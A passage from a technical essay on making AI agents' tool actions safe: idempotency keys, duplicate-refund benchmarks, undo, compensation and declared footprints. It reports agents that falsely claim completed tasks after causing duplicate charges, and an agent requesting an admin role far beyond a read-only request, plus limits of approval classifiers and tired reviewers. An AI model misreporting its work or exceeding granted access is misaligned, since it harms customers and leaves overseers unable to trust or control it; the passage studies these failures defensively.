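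Compensation can add two more errors. Suppose an agent charges a customer 120 euros for a booking, the reply goes missing, and a later step fails, so the software has to cancel the saga. If the charge never went through and the software sends 120 euros back by bank transfer, the company has refunded a charge it never made. If the charge did go through but the software treats it as failed and sends no refund, the customer has paid for a cancelled booking. The reply to the refund request may also go missing, leaving it unclear whether the customer got the money back.

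### Requests that are still in flight

Before retrying, the agent can check the payment service's list of refunds and send another only if the first is missing. This works when the first refund went through and only the acknowledgement was lost. But if the first request is still on its way, the refund won't be on the list yet, so the agent sends a second one, and the first arrives a minute later.

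*Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking solves this problem unless there is a limit on how long a request can stay in flight. The proof compares two situations. In the first, the refund request is lost, so the agent can complete the task only by sending it again, say within ten minutes. In the second, the request takes effect after an hour. The agent sees the same things during those ten minutes in both situations, so it sends the request again in the second one too, and the customer is refunded twice.

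If the service does guarantee a limit, the agent can wait and then check:

waiting time = longest time in flight + delay before a change appears in the list.

If the limit is 90 seconds and the list runs two minutes behind, the agent has to wait three and a half minutes. Few services publish such a limit.

Li also tested nine recent models on LIMBO, a benchmark of simulated services that can lose replies, delay requests or process a request twice. The benchmark compares each run with a ledger of what the services actually did. The six strongest models produced these results:

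| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply went missing | 0.5% |
| It took effect after the agent had stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

These models usually checked before retrying, which was enough in the first case. In the last case the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check. All these runs included an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, the duplicate rate on faults that a check could resolve rose from 12 to 22 percent, mostly because the weaker models checked less.

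Waiting helped when delays were short and predictable. If late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the check gave the right result in 99 percent of runs. If they took from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84 percent.

An unreliable way to check whether an action took effect can be worse than none. The six strongest models duplicated about 30 percent of the actions whose outcome they could look up but which they could not safely repeat, compared with 13 percent of those whose outcome they could not look up. When they had no way to look up the outcome, they usually asked a human operator. That operator was simulated and always knew whether the action had taken effect, whereas a real one would first have to find out.

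LIMBO counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, since a customer whose second charge is refunded has still been charged twice. Agents seldom reversed their duplicates. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to undo anything.

### What the receiver has to provide

An *idempotency key* is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver performs a repeated request only once. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, explains what the receiver does with a repeated key in three situations:

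- If the first request never arrived, the key is new and the receiver processes the request normally.
- If the first request stopped halfway, the receiver finishes the work, or starts again if its database rolled the first attempt back.
- If the first request succeeded and only the reply went missing, the receiver sends the saved reply again.

The sender can therefore retry without knowing which of these happened. A key also protects against a late request, because whichever copy arrives second has no effect.

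An idempotency key prevents a repeated action only while the receiver stores the key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its interface may delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. Stripe's newer version has a 30-day window, and Lead Bank keeps keys valid for 48 hours. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises businesses not to retry with either the old key or a new one after 24 hours. They should instead look up the payment and, if they still can't tell what happened, contact support before repeating it.

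Every attempt must carry the same key. Li gave four of the models a version of LIMBO in which every action that needed a key accepted one. With no other change, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In the tests with late requests, agents that reused the original key caused no duplicates in 432 retries. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

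Software that generates a random key has to save it before sending the request. If the company restores the agent from a checkpoint taken before the key existed, the agent may create a new key and pay twice. Software can instead calculate the key from the task and the details of the call, and get the same key after a restart. But if a task calls for two identical refunds, both get the same key and the customer receives only one.

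A *status query* is a request for the receiver to report what happened. It works only if the receiver supports such queries and gives a current answer that shows whether any earlier request is still pending. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that records each planned action before sending it. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the system doesn't repeat the action. It requests a receipt if the provider offers one, and otherwise leaves the outcome marked as unknown.

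A *completion record* is the receiver's stored evidence that it has carried out a particular request. The receiver must save the record and make the change in a single step. Otherwise, a crash between the two could lead it to pay twice, like the cash machine in the output commit problem. The company can't supply this record because its own log shows only that it sent the request.

All three methods therefore need support from the receiver. If a tool offers no such support and nobody can add it, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the workflow stop and ask a person to find out what happened.

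### UndoBench

*UndoBench*, from October 2026, measures how often agents recover from such faults on tasks they can otherwise do. It runs each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the service always made the change and the reply always went missing. The study covered 12 held-out workflows, such as renewing a subscription and making a wire transfer, with two models, two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 repetitions:

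12 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 2,880 pairs.

Without the fault, agents completed 2,406 tasks, or 83.54 percent. They recovered in 1,124 of those pairs, meaning that they also reached the goal with the fault and without a duplicate or missing effect:

1,124 ÷ 2,406 = 46.72 percent.

The rate varied with the recovery method:

| Recovery method | Recovered, among runs that succeeded without the fault | Trials with a duplicate |
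|---|---|---|
| Naive retry, up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| EvoUndo, restricted | 43.89% | 51.67% |

EvoUndo had no undo routines here and no access to the services' state, so it mostly fell back on retrying. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how the full method would perform.

The software attached a key to every change, but only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognized keys. With keys, agents recovered in 86 more runs than with naive retry, and 76 of these came from the two payment workflows. Recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent for subscription renewals and from 65 to 100 percent for wire transfers. The other ten additional recoveries were in a database task, where the database itself rejected duplicate entries. In five workflows without any such protection, retrying caused a duplicate every time, with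 or without a key.

Overall, keys raised the recovery rate by 10.72 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 24.23 points. Repeating a workflow 20 times improves the estimate for that workflow but gives no information about others, so the average rests on only 12 cases. A different 12, with more or fewer services that recognize keys, could give a very different average. There is little doubt that keys work where the service supports them, but how much they help across services in general is uncertain.

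The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. An extension ran another 2,880 pairs with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Without the fault, the newer models completed 79.20 percent of tasks. Among those runs, they recovered in 21.48 percent with naive retry and 33.20 percent with keys. The advantage of keys was again narrowly short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

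In naive retry, software resends the call after any error, so the model has little chance to investigate first. This helps explain why newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in about 66 percent of trials with naive retry. In Li's tests, where the model itself decided what to do, it did so in 14 percent of runs with faults that a check could resolve. The tasks differed, but Li also found that automatic retries alone cut the share of fully correct runs from 72 to 50 percent. *UndoBench*'s figures for naive retry are therefore better evidence against automatic retries than against the judgement of current models.

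The researchers then ran the commercial models with every service recognizing keys. Recovery rose to 97.24 percent, and no trial produced a duplicate. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 came before the agent had called any tool. In the other four, the service correctly ignored the repeated request, but the model then failed to finish the task.

A further test varied the moment of the fault in four workflows that make several changes each:

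| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Retry with a key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If a fault occurs before anything has changed, retrying is safe and the choice of recovery method hardly matters. A fault partway through a task is the hardest to recover from, because an idempotency key stops the service from repeating a call but doesn't repair a half-finished task. Checking what has already changed isn't always enough either. In one workflow, an interrupted software release left a lock file that blocked all further attempts, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

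### Choosing the next step from incomplete evidence

An agent that can't establish what happened may still have safe work to do. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes software that keeps a list of every state compatible with the evidence so far. After each action, the software works out what the action would lead to from each listed state and drops any result that contradicts the tool's reply.

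For the refund to customer 2041, the list starts with three states: the service has made the refund, the request has vanished, or the request is still in flight. The software then works as follows:

1. It asks the payment service for the current list of refunds. If the refund isn't there, the first state drops out.
2. It rejects any action that could do new harm in *any* remaining state, however unlikely that state is. A second refund without a key is out, because the first request may still arrive.
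3. It chooses among the remaining actions. If the original key is still valid, it can send the refund again. If the service guarantees a time limit, it can wait and ask again. It can also get on with another part of the task, or hand the problem to a person.
4. It reports success only if the goal has been met in every remaining state and no pending request could change that.

Zhu and colleagues first compared ways of making the choice in step 3, using 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead and three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules, all completed the same 28 cases safely. The planner incurred 188 units in fees, compared with 192 for the rules, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total rather than 0.14. A company could therefore use the rules and lose almost nothing. In three of the nine cases that no method completed, the service offered no way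 to find out what had happened.

They then tested whether the planner's advice helps language models. Two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each worked through 29 of the cases with and without a recommended next action. The software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. The models completed 30 of 58 runs with the advice and 9 of 58 without it. Unsafe proposals fell from 317 to 123, and false claims that the task was complete fell from 218 to 76. However, the experiment didn't include advice from the simple rules, which might have worked just as well, since the rules had matched the planner on their own.

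The method also depends on a complete list of possible outcomes, including how each future attempt could turn out. The software received this list, but companies rarely have one. Stripe's documentation, for example, explains how long a key lasts but doesn't list every way a refund can fail. If the true outcome is missing from the list, the software may approve a harmful action.

### What ExoFlow requires of each task

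Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ExoFlow*, present a system that runs workflows, in which some tasks use the results of others, and resumes them after a crash. It offers *exactly-once* execution, meaning that the results look as if no failure had occurred, even though a task may run more than once. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The developer has to tell the system which tasks always give the same result from the same inputs, and which have effects outside the workflow that it can't roll back.
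- A task with an outside effect must either be safe to repeat or come with a rollback function. That function must itself be safe to repeat, since a crash may interrupt it too.
- Before a task with an effect that can't be rolled back, ExoFlow must have saved enough earlier results that it will never have to repeat an unpredictable step leading up to that effect.
- The information that a rollback function needs must also survive a crash. To cancel a transaction with a randomly chosen number, for example, the system must have saved the number.

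The third condition is the output commit rule applied to unpredictable steps, which for an AI agent include the model's replies. Suppose a model's reply calls for a refund of 120 euros, Stripe makes the refund, and the machine crashes before saving the reply. After the restart, the model's new reply calls for 100 euros. If the software uses the old key, Stripe rejects the request because the amount has changed. If it uses a new key, the customer receives 220 euros. If ExoFlow had saved the first reply before sending the refund request, it would have repeated the same request with the same key, and the customer would have received 120 euros.

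Before a workflow starts, ExoFlow checks whether the planned checkpoints meet the last two conditions, and refuses to run it if they don't. By default it saves the result of every task, which is slower but always meets them. It doesn't verify a developer's claim that a task is safe to repeat, and whether a refund is safe to repeat depends on the payment service. A company that resumed a workflow two days after a crash could satisfy all of ExoFlow's checks and still issue the refund twice, because Stripe might already have deleted the key.

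## Whether undo removes the need for a declared footprint

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for *post-facto validation*, in which the model acts first and a person then judges the result. They compare this to judging a cake by tasting it, which is easier than checking the recipe. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or tool calls before running them, which is difficult because code is hard to read.

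Someone who reviews the account closure in advance has to work out what each call will do. Someone who reviews it afterwards has six recorded changes to check. Let F be the set of things the task should change, and R the set of things that software recorded as changed. The frame condition covers everything outside F, which may include millions of fields. But if the record is complete, nothing outside R has changed, so the reviewer only has to check that

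R ⊆ F,

which means that every recorded change is one the task should have made. The changes to undo are R ∖ F, the items in R that are not in F. The reviewer never has to write F down, only to decide whether each of six items belongs in it. Spotting a mistake on a list is usually easier than predicting it.

Patil and colleagues support the idea with examples, not an experiment, and they concede that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better. People also seem able to judge some plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3 percent of permission requests for single actions but 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. The figures don't show whether the users were right, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a description of the whole task than to individual commands.

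### What GoEx does when there is no undo

GoEx, Patil and colleagues' software for running a model's actions, pairs undo with *damage confinement*, which limits the harm from actions that can't be undone.

In GoEx, a developer can supply an undo for a web service call, or the model can write one. GoEx records whether each undo worked, so the model is "wrong at most once." For a database, GoEx can keep a transaction open until the user decides whether to commit it. For an action such as sending email, the user can let the model read messages but not send them. GoEx also looks for services named in the user's request and gives the model only their credentials. For example, a request to send a Slack message gives the model access to Slack but not to the user's bank.

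These limits are coarse declared footprints. Patil and colleagues describe them as a measure of how much risk the user will tolerate. For example, someone might accept a pizza being delivered to the wrong address but not give a model access to their bank account.

### Five premises for dropping the footprint

An operator who wants to do without declared footprints altogether needs five things to be true:

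1. Software records every effect of the task.
2. The operator can undo each effect or hold it back until a check.
3. Someone notices a mistake while there is still time to undo it.
4. The undo doesn't damage work that others have done since.
5. No serious harm happens before the undo.

If all five premises are true, a mistaken task leaves nothing important behind, and a declared footprint would only have saved the trouble of undoing it. The argument therefore depends on how far they hold when agents work in other companies' systems.

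### Recording every effect

An agent can bypass the recording software unless the operator first puts the agent in a sandbox that connects to the outside only through that software. The premise then holds for the agent's own calls.

A sandbox cannot record what other people do in response to an agent's actions. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) list eight ways an agent's outside effects can go wrong, including one they call *phantom compensation*. In their example, an agent sends an offer, a supplier acts on it, and the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but not the supplier's action. No call by the agent performed that action, and no compensating action can reverse it. They conclude that the only defence is to control whether and when outsiders can see an effect. The premise can therefore hold for what the agent does, but not for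 what others do because of it.

### Undoing each effect or holding it back

Gating handles many effects that can't be undone, but it fails when the agent needs a real reaction before it can continue. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user. The agent can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer, so the software can't hold the offer until the end of the task.

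Other failures are easier to avoid. In another of their examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the total 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. With quotes or temporary reservations, the software could have added up the prices before buying anything.

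Software can use such options only if it knows which tools offer them. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Providers can use four MCP labels to state whether a tool is read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. A single publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools and filled in all four labels. Of the remaining tools, 47 percent had no labels. None of the four labels covers how to undo a call or how long that stays possible.

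The operator therefore has to classify the tools, and the result depends on what counts as an undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call a change restorable only if a complete record of the old state exists, whoever is acting can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 MCP tools into five levels, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original ones and 67 were stricter. This comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which set is right. Some ratings differed over whether to count outsiders who might notice a change and over who has to be able to reverse it.

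Undo in outside systems is also rarely tested. Ding and colleagues found that the ability to reverse outside effects was even rarer than other kinds of rollback. They note that tau-bench checks whether an agent took the right action, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

An operator can make the premise true by refusing every call that can't be undone or held back. STRATUS refuses commands without an undo, and POLAR does much the same. Kang and colleagues designed POLAR to also return the planned undo so that a person can inspect it before approving the call. But refusing calls is still a limit, set in advance, on what the agent may change. The undo helps the operator decide where to set that limit.

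### Noticing the mistake in time

An agent that closes the wrong account gets no error message, and it may not flag the mistake itself. In Li's tests, agents that had caused a duplicate usually reported the task as complete.

People review an agent's work unreliably when they have to do it often. Anthropic describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected an agent's requests. At one point, the test software replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers made these decisions before the agent acted, so the experiment doesn't show how well people judge results. But someone who has to approve a list of changes after every task could also stop reading it.

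An automated check, which doesn't get tired, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But a command can look dangerous by itself, while the closure of account 3388 looks normal. In their paper on Cordon, Chen and colleagues make the general point that a check can't tell a permitted course of events from a forbidden one if both look the same to it. Closing account 2041 and closing account 3388 each involve a balance, a refund, some deleted files and an email. A check that examines only these changes must pass both or reject both.

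Runtimes such as Cordon deal with this by including the task in the check. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly lets a task commit only if it meets its own conditions and preserves certain rules about the data. Someone still has to supply those conditions for each task.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, doubt that any check of a user's intent can be conclusive, even after the agent has acted. A company can confirm that an agent stayed within its budget, but it can't observe what the user had in mind, and a user who accepts a result may only be tolerating it. This seems too pessimistic in the case of the wrongly closed account, because the company can look up which customer asked for the closure. It is more convincing for decisions the request left open, such as whether to delete the invoices. Even the annotators in the office benchmark couldn't reach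 a verdict on every write.

To notice a mistake, a reviewer therefore has to know what the task should have changed, which is the same knowledge needed to write a footprint. With undo, the reviewer can supply that knowledge later and only for the items on the list. This saves work, but only until the shortest deadline for undoing an item passes.

### Preserving the work of others

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else has changed something before the undo. In their file tests, an agent edited a text file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the software then tried to remove the agent's edit:

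| Undo method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Remove the agent's edit and merge | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. The two careful methods protected the colleague's work, but when both edits affected the same line, the agent's mistake stayed until a person dealt with it.

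Two other cases could mislead an operator into thinking that the undo had worked. In the first, an agent committed a change in Git, a colleague then committed another, and the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's change and kept the agent's. In the second, an agent created a database table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the colleague's row. A test that only compares the state before the task with the state after the undo would count this as a success.

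A condition on the undo can prevent such damage. For the billing row, the instruction could be "set the balance to 120 if it is still 0." This correctly leaves a clerk's later change to 150 alone. But if a new charge of 30 euros has raised the balance to 30, the instruction does nothing, although it should have restored the missing 120.

Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to probe particular claims and ran the edits one after another, so the tests don't measure how often such conflicts occur. They show that an undo can protect later work if it is allowed to stop and leave the problem to a person. The premise is then true only because the undo is sometimes incomplete.

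### Harm before the undo

A change that is easy to reverse can still do a lot of harm before anyone reverses it. Suppose an agent switches off the checkout page of a shop that earns 200 euros an hour. Switching it back on takes one click, but the shop will have lost about 17 euros if someone notices after five minutes and 12,000 if nobody notices for a 60-hour weekend. Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity for this reason.

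Some harm is immediate and cannot be undone. Once an agent discloses a diagnosis, reversing the action does not make it private again. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for building more ways to reverse agents' actions, but acknowledges that nothing can undo physical harm caused by an agent operating a robot.

The operator can hold such actions back, or limit how much an agent can lose before anyone looks. For example, a company might let an agent refund up to 200 euros a day without a check. The agent could still refund the wrong customer, but the loss would be small enough to accept. The premise then holds because someone limited the harm before the task began. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent safety, also puts prevention first. Its software saves the old state before a destructive action, but this comes after three measures meant to stop harmful actions. For actions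 in outside systems, *Parallax* relies more on those measures and recommends human approval for irreversible actions.

### Framing, atomicity and compensation

The argument for substitution is easier to assess if we separate three guarantees that people often group as "safety." Let s be the state before a task, s′ the state after it and s″ the state after any compensating actions. Let E be the effects in the agent's plan and A the effects that actually occur.

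*Framing* is the frame condition:

s′(x) = s(x) for every x outside F.

*Atomicity* means that the effects take place together or not at all:

A = E or A = ∅.

*Compensation* means that the later state is equivalent to the earlier one:

s″ ≈ s,

where ≈ stands for whatever kind of equivalence the operator has chosen. For simplicity, this version assumes that nobody else changes anything in between.

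Suppose F is the footprint for closing the account of customer 2041. The guarantees then give different verdicts on the same events:

| What happens | Framing | Atomicity | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes account 2041 | Holds | Holds | Not used |
| The agent closes account 2041 but stops after the refund | Holds | Fails | Not used |
| The agent closes account 3388 | Fails | Holds | Not used |
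| The agent closes account 3388 and the company reverses what it can | Holds for the balance, fails for the inbox | Holds | Depends on whether the two emails count |

The third row shows why better transactions can't replace a footprint. If the payment, storage and mail services could all join one transaction with the billing database, which today's services don't allow, the agent's plan would go through in full, with no crash, conflict or leftover. It would still close the wrong customer's account, because the plan was wrong and atomicity only ensures that a plan is carried out completely or not at all.

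Compensation can't replace a footprint either, because it doesn't determine which effects to reverse. If every effect can be undone exactly, undoing everything satisfies the frame condition for any footprint, even an empty one, but it also reverses the changes the company wanted. If the agent correctly closes account 2041 and then closes 3388 by mistake, undoing everything reopens both. To reverse only the mistake, the company needs R ∖ F, which it can't work out without knowing what belongs in F.

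Enforcing a footprint can leave a task half done. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that is renting a flat for its user. It may pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed, and it may send only the documents that the application requires. After the agent has paid, the letting agency's own agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security program correctly blocks the request and ends the task, so the user loses the deposit, which no compensating action can recover. Framing holds because the agent stayed within its footprint, but atomicity fails because it paid the deposit without completing the application.

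Bhatia and Neuman recommend asking the user before ending such a task, since some people would rather hand over the documents than lose the deposit. They also propose that whoever grants a permission should attach the compensating action to it, so that one document contains both the footprint and the undo. If the first agent passes the permission to another company's agent, the compensating action goes with it.

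### Where footprints return

The software described so far depends on several kinds of information that someone has to provide before the agent acts:

- *Resource scopes* make up what Mohammadi and colleagues themselves call a transaction's footprint. If an adapter can't tell beforehand which resource a call will affect, it registers everything the call might touch and narrows the list once the result is known.
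- *Effect classes* determine whether a call runs at once or waits.
- *The boundary of mediation* separates what the agent can reach from what it can't.
- *Protected undo data* adds a condition: if U is the undo data, every footprint has to satisfy F ∩ U = ∅.

The boundary and the protected data are limits in the full sense because they forbid changes, which scopes and classes don't do. If the agent asks for row 3388, the adapter lists it, much as a database locks whichever row a transaction uses. An operator can turn the list into a limit by adding a pre-commit hook that checks the list against a set of allowed resources, but that set is a declared footprint.

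Some kinds of undo also require someone to list the changes before they are made. Database logs and snapshots don't, but an operator working in someone else's system usually has to save particular values before a call. Waghmare and Sufi require a declaration of what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the software can't confirm that it has saved the data, it treats the call as harder to undo. They warn that if the same call also makes a payment, changes access rights or starts an automated process, a saved copy of a private file doesn't cover those effects. Whoever writes the declaration therefore has to know everything the call will change.

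### Once per tool or once per task

A defender of undo can answer that these declarations are much less work than footprints. Someone writes an adapter once for each tool, and every later task can use it. In Atomix, an adapter takes about 17 lines of code, so 40 tools would need

40 × 17 = 680 lines.

The footprint for closing one account has four entries, so a company that closes 1,000 accounts a month would have to write 4,000 entries a month if it wrote each footprint separately.

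That comparison overstates the work footprints require, since the entries differ only in the customer's number. The company could write one template for closing accounts and fill in the number each time. Each routine task would then require only getting that number from a reliable source and entering it. For an open-ended request, such as "sort out this customer's complaint," nobody can write a template, so declarations that cover a whole tool have a large advantage.

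Declarations for tools aren't quite permanent either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The same tool can also behave differently in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text. Text in a simple form came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. No single label for "close tab" is right for all these cases.

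A more serious problem is that a tool's description can't specify which account a particular task concerns, in this case 2041. When the agent closes account 3388 instead, the billing adapter correctly reports the change to row 3388 and records how to restore it. That makes the mistake easier to undo, but the company needs information about the task to recognize it as a mistake.

Software can sometimes get this information from the request, so nobody has to write it out. PAuth derives an exact limit when the request is concrete enough. Claude Code's auto mode, which is less exact, uses an AI classifier to check the agent's calls, concentrating on those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked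 this because the role went far beyond the request.

Such a classifier limits each task with almost no burden on the user, and it focuses on the calls for which undo is least reliable. But it can be wrong, as it was for 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It would probably also miss the account closure unless something indicated that the customer number was wrong. When two customers have the same name, the request may not contain enough information for any software to infer the right footprint.

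### Whether undo makes people or agents less careful

People may make more mistakes when mistakes are easy to reverse, because they have less reason to avoid consequences they are protected from. Economists call this *moral hazard*. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises this concern about rollback, since whoever runs the recovery system would bear the consequences of careless oversight. Bhatia and Neuman expect developers to let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, because this avoids annoying questions and undo hides most of the errors. They present this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working agent systems. Cline's advice to approve actions automatically because checkpoints exist is at least an example of the reasoning they describe.

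Experiments with people in virtual reality offer some indirect evidence. In *UndoPort* (2023), participants teleported through corridors and collected coins. When they could undo a teleport, they made significantly more errors, with no significant difference in the time they needed. The researchers suspect that participants paid less attention to avoiding errors because going back was easy. In *Just Undo It* (2024), participants with undo felt more successful but didn't consistently perform better. Some said they were "not afraid to make mistakes."

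This behavior may have been sensible. A wrong turn in a virtual corridor wastes only a moment, and trying each corridor in turn can be as good as thinking about it. The habit becomes dangerous when people carry it over to places where undo doesn't work. *Alas I am Undone*, an essay from when Word 6 was new, argued that undo in ordinary software encourages users to take risks, and that some of their mistakes may turn out to be permanent. A programmer who has restored dozens of files from checkpoints might give just as little thought to approving a command that deletes a remote database.

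The most direct evidence on AI agents is the small test by Zhao and colleagues, in which older models acted more often when promised an undo. The researchers also gave the agents a tool for restoring the record, so the test doesn't show whether the promise or the tool caused the increase.

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have watched the agent more closely as it worked instead of approving actions in advance. Anthropic didn't compare users with and without checkpoints, so undo may not have caused either change.

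Two proposals would restore some of the penalty for a mistake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests using the terms of insurance policies, and insurers could presumably charge careless operators more. Bhatia and Neuman want every triggered compensating action to count permanently against the reputation of the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near misses. That could penalize agents for working as intended if they solve problems by trying several plans and rolling back the failures. Recording only mistakes that reached other people's systems would avoid this, and it would also show operators whether their agents make more such mistakes after they gain an undo.
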